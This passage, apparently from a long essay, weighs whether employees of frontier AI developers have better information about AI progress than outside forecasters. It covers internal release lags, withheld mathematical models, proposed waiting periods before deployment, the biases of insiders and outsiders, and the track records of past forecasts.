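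Greenblatt updated his views after the announcement, which came six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model. He lacked important information only briefly, which is roughly consistent with Buck's estimate. Forecasters without his contacts would have found it harder to make many of the same guesses.

### What the estimate leaves out

Buck counts only information and sets aside other benefits of working at a frontier developer, such as using the newest models for research. One of his readers thought this left out a lot, because people learn more from running their own experiments, or questioning colleagues who ran them, than from reading the results. An employee who doubts that a trend will continue can sometimes test it, while an outside forecaster has to wait for the next release.

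Another reader pointed out that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before anyone there knows whether it will succeed. Many such ideas fail, so an employee who knows about them still can't tell what will happen, but she learns which possibilities to take seriously. The reader found this much more informative than Twitter posts, but did not claim that Buck should change his overall estimate.

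Working at a frontier AI developer can also make people worse informed. Employees who are sure that their company alone knows how to achieve some capability may ignore outside research on it, just as many established companies dismissed startups that later challenged them. This would reduce the value of the job in Buck's comparison, though nobody has estimated by how much.

### If AI speeds up research

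Buck expected the employees' advantage to shrink in the short term, as competition pushed companies to release models faster. But he thought it might grow much larger near an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. If a company's own models speed up its research and give it a secure lead, it has less reason to release them and can keep the best ones for internal use. Outsiders might also hear less gossip.

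Outsiders could also learn less from the products that companies do release. Companies earn higher margins on finished applications, such as coding agents, than on direct access to a model, and these applications make it harder to tell what the underlying model is doing. Buck thought regulation and employee pressure might instead lead companies to reveal more, especially after a visible accident.

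A participant in another forum discussion, *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, was less worried. They thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely because it seemed to require a discontinuous jump in progress. They also thought the evidence so far pointed against secrecy, but accepted that the situation could change quickly.

The same 2.5-month gap would matter more if progress were faster. Buck worries that being two months behind could then make much of his research irrelevant, and that companies or governments might make irreversible decisions before outsiders knew enough to comment.

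Redwood Research did not edit the essay in the weeks after publication, and Buck does not appear to have revised his estimate since. He made the estimate before METR's report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research, and he expected that kind of acceleration to widen the gap.

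## The view that the gap is large and growing

Buck thought outsiders were only a few months behind, but expected them to fall further behind if AI sped up research inside the companies. Others think this is already starting to happen. In their view, outside forecasters work from an increasingly outdated picture of AI and should give more weight to what insiders say.

Stix and colleagues, writing for the research group Apollo Research, set out much of the argument in April 2025. Acharya and Delaney's essay *The Hidden AI Frontier* followed in AI Frontiers in August 2025. The podcast host Patel published a more detailed version on December 2, 2026. All of these writers argue mainly from developers' incentives, because outsiders can observe little of what developers do.

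### Why developers might keep their best models to themselves

A company that releases a model has to do a lot of work that its own researchers don't need. Patel's examples include filters that block dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review and public relations. The company also has to train the model to do things that customers want but that contribute nothing to AI research, such as designing slides. This work takes people and computing power away from building the next model.

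A company loses more capability to this diversion when progress is faster. Suppose that preparing a release sets its research back by two weeks. Its models end up about 8% less capable than they would otherwise have been if capability doubles every four months, and 27% less capable if it doubles every month.

A release also helps competitors, who can use the model in their own research or train their models on its outputs. The AI Frontiers essay describes an early case of a company keeping a tool to itself, in which Google encouraged its engineers to use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Stix and colleagues imagine a company expanding from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They think such a company might also stay quiet to slow the race, since rivals who don't know how far behind they are have less reason to hurry.

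Patel also expects releases to become politically riskier. He thinks AI is a year or two from fully automating some white-collar jobs, though labor market data do not show this yet. If every release threatened the jobs of another group of workers, companies might fear a public or government backlash. They could avoid much of it by using the models only internally.

The US government has already delayed some releases. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on a blog connected with the AI Futures Project, notes that the government placed export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The controls on Fable may also have delayed its internal deployment, but they did not delay its development.

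Patel also argues that companies have less to gain from releasing models, because they expect to earn far more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling a little more access to today's models. He cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the fund estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's own use would therefore have risen from at most 11% of outside use to about 50%. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

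These are an investor's estimates, not Anthropic's figures. Even if they are right, a developer still has to pay for its chips, and Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute by the fall of 2026. It could give up its customers only if investors or a government paid instead. Investors have funded at least one company on these terms, Safe Superintelligence. It plans to make a single product, a safe superintelligence, so Stix and colleagues think it very likely that the public will never get its earlier models. But its funding doesn't show that investors would replace the revenue of a company as large as Anthropic, and Patel himself thinks developers have yet to reach the point where they no longer need customers.

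### The same lag at a faster pace

Patel's other argument is that when progress accelerates, the same release lag hides a larger difference in capability, so the gap would grow even if companies kept releasing models as quickly as they do now. AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If so, each month of lag now hides about twice as much progress.

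The public waited 15 weeks for a model in the class of Claude Mythos Preview. Between August and November 2026, the scores of Anthropic's internal models rose by about 3.5 points a month on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, a 15-week lag keeps about 12 points of progress out of public view, or about six at half the pace.

The actual gap has usually been smaller. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart from METR's report to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 if he allowed for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable. In December, Anthropic published figures that put its best internal model 6.9 points ahead.

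An increase from 5 to 6.9 points doesn't show that the gap is growing, because one figure is an average and the other is for a single moment. The gap jumps whenever the company finishes a stronger model and shrinks when it releases one, so establishing a trend would require data from several cycles.

Release lags measured in months do not show a clear increase either. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after pretraining it, compared with 15 weeks for Mythos. The case for a growing gap therefore depends on faster progress and on a prediction about how companies will behave.

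### Models withheld in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Stix and colleagues found only a few public examples of long internal use, and they acknowledged that the evidence was limited. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

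When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The AI Frontiers essay reported that the public would not get this model for months. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that in 2026 Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

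On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an "internal frontier model". The announcement linked that phrase to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which suggests the same model produced both. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) dates the Navier–Stokes announcement to September. In late November, Mills still described the model behind the October results as unreleased.

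Anthropic also had at least one unreleased mathematical model. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 10, 2026) described progress by an unreleased research version of Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with an unreleased research version. The August post does not establish whether both results came from the same model.

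| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | First announcement | Availability | Release lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Summer 2025 | Summer 2025 | Months from release on August 28, 2025 | Several months | AI Frontiers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Selected partners from April 7; public model of the same class on June 9 | 15 weeks to the public model | Maheshwari and colleagues; Anthropic |
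| Claude research version used on the zeta function | August 10, 2026, or earlier | August 10, 2026 | Unreleased when announced | Unknown | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model behind the October mathematics results | September 2026, if it also worked on Navier–Stokes | September or October 2026 | Unreleased on November 24 | At least 7 weeks | OpenAI; Mills |
| Claude research version behind the Riemann proof announced in November | November 20, 2026, or earlier | November 20, 2026 | Unreleased on November 24 | Unknown; at least 15 weeks if it was the August model | Harrison Dupré; Mills |

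The lags for the mathematical models are minimums, because the companies have not published the dates when staff first used them. The table also leaves out any model its developer never disclosed, so the longest lags could be missing. But some of these models may have been research prototypes that nobody intended to sell, so a lag does not necessarily mean that a company held back a finished product.

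### What developers announced anyway

The public couldn't use these models, but it soon heard about several of them. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview six weeks after staff got access. OpenAI followed its September announcement with hundreds of further results in October. This fits the view that the gap is small, because a company can publish what a model has done without releasing the model.

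OpenAI gave some idea of how often its model failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, the company tried about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, or one group for roughly every 11 problems. This is a crude success rate, since a group may cover several problems and some problems are much harder than others, but it is more informative than one famous proof. Researchers outside OpenAI objected that the model was closed, so they could not test it themselves.

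Alpöge announced his proof before he had written a formal paper. Harrison Dupré reports that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge released millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), he called the timing "horrible" but said he "could not live" if he waited longer. He had apparently already waited some time. Still, a company determined to hide its model's abilities would hardly have let him announce the proof.

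Developers may be unusually willing to disclose results in mathematics, though. A proof brings prestige, outsiders can check it, and it does little to help rivals build a better model. A discovery about training methods would help rivals much more, so a developer has a stronger reason to keep it secret. Quick announcements of mathematical results therefore don't show that developers would be as open about AI research, which matters more for forecasts of further progress.

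These announcements do not always prepare outsiders for the next result, either. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and in August Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Alpöge's proof, which arrived just over three months later, may have used different techniques, but an outsider who relied on Anthropic's statement would have had little warning of it.

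### What Axios's sources said

Mills published her report in the news outlet Axios on November 24. Her sources said the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than the public ones. They also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones.

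The companies did not dispute this account in the replies Mills printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills gives no test scores or dates for the models, so "far more powerful" could describe gaps of very different sizes. The 6.9-point lead that Anthropic disclosed ten days later was slightly larger than the difference between OpenAI's o1 and o3 on the same index. A researcher might reasonably call that lead a large improvement, although it represents only about two months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. The sources may therefore have been right about the models even if outsiders were not far behind in time. Mills also writes that the internal models had not yet far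 surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, which rules out the most extreme interpretation.

Because the two dozen sources were anonymous, readers can't tell how many had used the models themselves and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. People who were worried may also have been more willing to talk to a reporter. The sources' accounts are good evidence that a debate was taking place, but their agreement does little to establish the size of the gap.

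The debate over whether to release the best models may matter more to a forecaster than the adjective. If either company decides to stop releasing its best models, outsiders will never get them, instead of getting them some months late. Mills reports one possible compromise, in which companies keep the models to themselves but offer products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders would then see some of what the models could do but would find it harder to test them.

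### When an outsider should defer

Suppose an outside forecaster expects AI to automate most AI research in 2031, while people at a frontier developer expect this in 2028. If everyone had access to the same models, she might attribute much of the difference to the insiders' optimism. But if the insiders had spent the past two months working with a model she had never seen, more of the difference could reflect evidence she lacked. She would then have good reason to move her forecast towards theirs, and to move it further as the gap in evidence grew.

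An outside forecaster who wants to defer to insiders would have to find ones who have the relevant evidence, since a company may limit access to a model to a small group of its staff. She should also defer more on questions about the next year than on those about the next decade, unless the insiders have seen a lasting change in the pace of progress and not just one better model.

### Patel's proposal for a public waiting period

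In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period for new models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. A developer would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

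Patel would bar companies from using a model to help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Companies would not have to release every model they trained and could take the time they needed to build safeguards. But in his example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable was also available to the public.

If Anthropic had still launched Fable on June 9, Patel's rule would have kept Mythos out of AI research until September 7, more than six months after staff first had access. But the rule would have given Anthropic a strong reason to release Fable sooner, which is largely the rule's purpose.

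Before Patel suggested this, Brinton had proposed on November 24 that companies should use only publicly released models for internal research. *Beware delaying public deployment* had earlier favored releasing models publicly first if they could automate all or nearly all AI research. It also warned that society would have less time to react if the gap grew. In the scenario *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the rapid progress as it happens, which contributes to the lack of an effective response.

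One objection is that people would misuse the models. For instance, a determined user might get past the safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company that can't trust its model and monitoring enough for public use should trust them even less for building a more powerful successor. He thinks the safety problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do this research.

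His reply is persuasive when the company doubts the model itself, but less so when the danger comes from users. A criminal might trick a well-behaved model into helping build a biological weapon, while the company's own researchers are unlikely to do this. The company could then have a good reason to use the model internally without releasing it.

*Beware delaying public deployment* is more cautious about misuse than Patel. It argues that delaying releases probably reduces misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over the following years, and is likely to be harmful in the long term. One reason is that people would be less prepared if a much stronger model came out all at once. The author rates the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low, so this part of the argument may not apply to later models.

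Acharya and Delaney also see a use for the period before release, when security firms could use an internal model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. A company could still give these firms early access under Patel's rule, but each week of it would also delay the company's own research, so the company would be under pressure to keep the defenders' head start short.

Another objection, on security grounds, is that foreign rivals could use a newly released American model to speed up their own AI research while its developer had to wait. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that helping other developers is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, and notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block such use. Refusals would not fully solve the problem, because a rival could still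 train its own model on the public model's answers to other questions.

The proposal might not slow progress much, either. Lifland estimates that Amodei's original waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. The delay is that short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Patel's version could cause a longer delay, since the 90 days would start only at release. AdamYedidia, who supports Patel's amendment, doubts that 90 days of public use without trouble would be much evidence that a model could safely build its successor.

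The rule would help outside forecasters a lot, because they could test each model for three months before it began to speed up its developer's research. But Patel's answer to the security objection would reduce this benefit. If the public version refused to do AI research, most outsiders could not measure the ability that matters most for predicting a research speed-up, and would still depend on the developer or on evaluators with special access for that information.

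## The view that insiders' forecasts should be discounted

Patel and others think outsiders should defer more to insiders as the information gap grows. Critics reply that people already defer to insiders too much. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor made this case and urged journalists, policymakers and AI researchers to stop trusting insiders' predictions.

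Narayanan and colleagues were writing soon after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all had trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had assured people that larger models would keep bringing large gains for years to come. Many now changed their minds, including Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and probably the best-known advocate of larger models. Narayanan and colleagues thought the limits had been obvious all along and that very little new evidence had appeared. The sudden reversal suggested to them that insiders were guessing like everyone else.

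They accepted that insiders had seen unreleased models, but thought this put them at most a few months ahead, too little to matter much in a three-year forecast. That is right if progress continues at the same pace. If the pace changes, information that is three months old can make a forecast ten months late, as in the earlier example. They also wrote that whistleblowers who had hinted at knowing more about the safety of AI models turned out to rely mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because METR has since found an acceleration inside Anthropic that led many outsiders to change their forecasts.

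Even much better evidence may not make up for a bias. Suppose an insider's predicted dates are two years too early on average, with random errors of about one year, while an outsider's are right on average, with random errors of about two years. The insider's typical error is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 years, which is slightly worse than the outsider's two years. Anyone who knew the size of the bias could subtract it and would then prefer the insider's forecast, so the choice between them depends heavily on how large the biases are.

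### Money

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83 a share. According to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026), its roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at that price, or $44 million each on average. Early employees raise that average a lot. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of them have more than $10 million, so a typical holding may be nearer to $10 million. If so, a 10% fall in the share price would cost a typical employee about $1 million.

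The share price depends on the growth investors expect, so employees gain if the public believes that powerful AI is close, and they may find it easier to believe this themselves. Companies have a similar incentive when they raise money. Around the time of its listing in 2026, SpaceX, which now also presents itself as an AI company, predicted that its AI sales could eventually reach $26.5 trillion. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, points out that this is more than China's GDP. He also quotes the MIT economist Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who says AI is already a bubble. Even if Gensler is right, the insiders' technical forecasts could still be right too, since investors can overpay for a technology that improves as fast as its makers predict.

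If money biases forecasts, they should change when a forecaster's financial interests change. Narayanan and colleagues think Sutskever's did. At OpenAI he had a reason to promote larger models, because the company needed money to build them. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which had much less capital and had to convince investors that it could still compete. He began to say that scale alone was no longer enough. But he changed his message at about the time developers were reporting disappointing results, so those results may have changed his mind.

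Anthropic's listing could provide a better test. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Employees who sell and stay keep the same access to information but have less money at stake. If they started to predict later dates than colleagues who kept their shares, that would be good evidence of financial bias. Forecasts from employees who leave would be harder to interpret because those people also lose their access. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raises the possibility that many will leave.

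Anthropic's leaders seem to take the problem of money seriously. The seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also asks job candidates about the possibility of its shares falling to zero, because Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. The question probably doesn't filter out many people, since candidates can guess what the interviewer wants to hear.

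### Selection

A company's employees could be too optimistic as a group even if the company had no influence on what they believed. Suppose ten equally well-informed researchers expect AI to automate most AI research in 2028, 2030, 2032 and so on up to 2046. Their average is 2037. If the four with the earliest dates go to work for frontier developers, the insiders' average is 2031, although they know no more than the other six. The six who remain outside have an average of 2041, so the outsiders are biased in the other direction.

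AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for this bias in a collection of public predictions. Researchers working specifically on human-level AI expected it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts thought selection explained part of the difference but could not rule out that the specialists knew more. The predictions were made well before today's companies and models existed, so the gap is weak evidence of how large the bias is now.

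Anthropic selects people partly for their beliefs. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a "culture interview" about candidates' values and views on AI risk. The interviewer can reject someone who has passed every technical round. Candidates who worry only about the everyday risks of AI products rarely get through. People who worry about larger dangers probably tend to expect powerful AI sooner, though the interview doesn't appear to test for that expectation directly.

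Some people who expect advanced AI to take longer still join frontier developers. Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, predicted in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in every area, was about a decade away. Fortune (2025) reported that he called his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pretraining team.

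Researchers can separate selection from inside knowledge by recording people's forecasts before they join a frontier developer. If their dates were already early, selection is the likelier explanation. If the dates move after they join, the cause is probably what they learned, whom they met or what they were paid. Daniel Kokotajlo's published forecasts allow this comparison. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, and led the work on *AI 2027* after he left. He expected rapid progress both times, so he can't have got this view from the job.

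Kokotajlo's case is consistent with selection, but it doesn't show a bias. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical forecasts Kokotajlo made in 2021 had held up, including that chatbots would turn into agents and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If developers attract people who expect fast progress, and those people turn out to be right, selection makes insiders' forecasts more accurate.

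### A shared social setting

People may also come to agree with their colleagues after they are hired. Narayanan and colleagues describe insiders as living in a bubble and believing the hype they sell to others. The researchers think the reversal of late 2024 happened so quickly because companies find it much easier to admit a problem once another company has done so. Conformity may partly explain the reversal, but the companies had also run into similar technical problems at about the same time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had just shown them another way to make progress.

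Information about staff turnover is also ambiguous. Huxiu reports that engineers are eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and that 80% of Anthropic's staff stay for at least two years. New arrivals bring their former colleagues' opinions, but also knowledge of another company. Huxiu adds that candidates do much better in the culture interview if they can make a well-argued criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that the company isn't looking for conformity.

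One could test for conformity by asking employees for private forecasts before and after they discuss a question. If their answers converged even though nobody had offered new evidence, the group would be less informative than its size suggested. Forecasting tournaments reduce some of the pressure to conform by rewarding accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which discusses one such tournament, suggests that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than experts in a field, but cautions that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to AI.

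Well-connected outsiders, such as the Redwood researchers who share a building with developers' staff, are not free of the same influence.

### The latest internal result

Insiders may give too much weight to whatever they saw last. Anthropic's internal models gained six points on its capabilities index between August and September 2026, but only 4.5 over the next two months. An employee who expected another six points each month would have forecast a November score 7.5 points too high. An outsider who saw none of these scores and extended the longer public trend could not have made this mistake.

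One could test for overreaction by looking at how people's forecasts change over time. When people use evidence well, nobody can predict whether their next revision will be up or down. If employees' predicted dates jumped earlier each time a model finished training and then drifted later over the following months, the employees would be overreacting. This test requires forecasts made at regular intervals, which developers would have to collect from their staff.

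The events of late 2024 suggest that insiders can overreact in either direction. Some insiders became pessimistic about larger models after the latest results disappointed them. Narayanan and colleagues warned that this pessimism was premature, because the companies might still fix technical problems or find new data. They also correctly predicted that reasoning models would bring rapid gains in the short term. Some outsiders therefore judged the situation better than the insiders who had changed their minds, but discounting these insiders' forecasts would have meant expecting more progress.

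### Knowledge that does not carry over

Even an unbiased insider can lack the expertise a question requires. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon AI transforms society will depend more on the speed of human and organizational change. They think many AI chief executives overlook this when they predict a century of progress within a few years.

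They give the example of new medicines, where AI may speed up discovery but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. An insider who knows that AI will instead make discovery 20 times faster can improve this forecast by only 0.2 years, while someone who knows that regulators are about to halve the length of trials can improve it by four years.

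Some insiders do consider such limits. In the essay that Kapoor and colleagues cite for the compressed century, Amodei discusses clinical trials and argues that they will go faster when drugs work better. But that depends mostly on medicine and regulation, so Anthropic's test scores can't show whether he is right.

Good results inside a company may not even predict how well a product will work for customers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a hospital tool that did well in internal tests and far worse in use. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. But developers can check much of their own research by measuring whether a new model is better, so agents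 that write poor papers may still speed up that research.

Economists and superforecasters have more relevant experience with questions about work and business than insiders do. The economist Ezra Karger helps lead a survey panel at the Forecasting Research Institute that includes both groups. Gizmodo reports that the panel's experts thought AI leaders' timeline of rapid progress was unlikely. Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist, wants the panel to replace "overconfident proclamations" with precise predictions.

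Some private information would help little with some of the panel's questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists predicted what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies in 2040 would have at most a year's experience. The median expert answered 7.8% and superforecasters answered 10%. Someone who knew an unreleased model's coding score would still have to guess how managers will organize their teams, what junior staff will cost and whether the industry will be growing. The same experts did badly at forecasting coding ability itself. They expected the best model to score 14% on a difficult benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

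Outsiders who are good at technical forecasting face the same difficulty. Nardo found that most of Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions from 2021 had failed, including one that the internet would split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. But insiders may have an advantage in forecasting adoption over the next few months, since a developer can see its customers' usage and spending before anyone else can.

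### Reasons to understate progress

Insiders also have reasons to make progress look slower than it is. A dangerous capability may attract regulation, as when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable. Rivals can infer from evidence of fast progress that a new method works, and talk of automation may alarm workers and voters.

One way to look for this bias is to check whether developers withhold results that make them look dangerous. Epoch AI's survey of predictions for 2025 gives some evidence that they don't always. Many participants expected companies not to report high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, to avoid more scrutiny. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, and Epoch AI thought this assumption was one of the main reasons. But a single benchmark can't show what companies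 do with more sensitive results.

Some insiders have spoken out at their own expense. Mills's *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic and warn the public. He told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". A desire to raise the value of his shares can't explain his warning. His sacrifice is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't rule out that selection or the influence of colleagues shaped his views. His warning was also about safety rather than the date of any particular advance.

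### Outsiders' own incentives

Outsiders' careers can also depend on their forecasts. A writer known for doubting AI may lose readers by changing her mind, and an organization that studies a danger finds it easier to raise money if donors think the danger is near. Both bold and skeptical predictions can attract an audience. Fortune quoted one executive who wrote that if Karpathy's interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

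Critics of insiders have such interests too. *Is AI progress slowing down?* opened with an advertisement for *AI Snake Oil*, a book by Narayanan and Kapoor. Kapoor and colleagues made their argument about human and organizational change while announcing a nonprofit that will study such change. These interests are much smaller than a typical Anthropic employee's shareholding, but people may find a reputation harder to give up than shares.

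If reputation were biasing outsiders, they would probably resist evidence against the position they are known for. Narayanan and Kapoor have not obviously done so. In 2024 they said it was impossible to predict whether AI progress would slow down. By November 2026 they expected progress to continue quickly and planned to test for early signs that AI was automating AI research.

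## Whose forecasts have been more accurate

Reasons for bias suggest which way a group is likely to err, but past forecasts are needed to measure by how much. In Todd's comparison from October 2026, the general public and superforecasters were among the groups that most underestimated AI progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done pretty well by taking what company leaders expected within six months and allowing six to 18 months for it.

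### What most forecasters missed

Several of Todd's figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. Todd joined that August, so he can compare his forecasts with other panelists'. He forecast that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Most panelists expected less. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

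Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers may have been too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says AI solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September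 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who had predicted this kind of progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

These errors continue an older pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and by 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the outcomes concerned AI:

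| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

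The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, though still less than one in four. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So a general reluctance to believe in new technology can't explain why they underestimated AI.

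Individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the algorithm.

Superforecasters may not keep predicting slower progress than experts. The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Anyone who moves superforecasters' dates earlier because their past forecasts were too slow could be correcting an error that the superforecasters have already corrected.

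### Outsiders who came close

Some people without inside access did much better. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 replied. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior. Of the 73% who said they had experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

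| Question | Level at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
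| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

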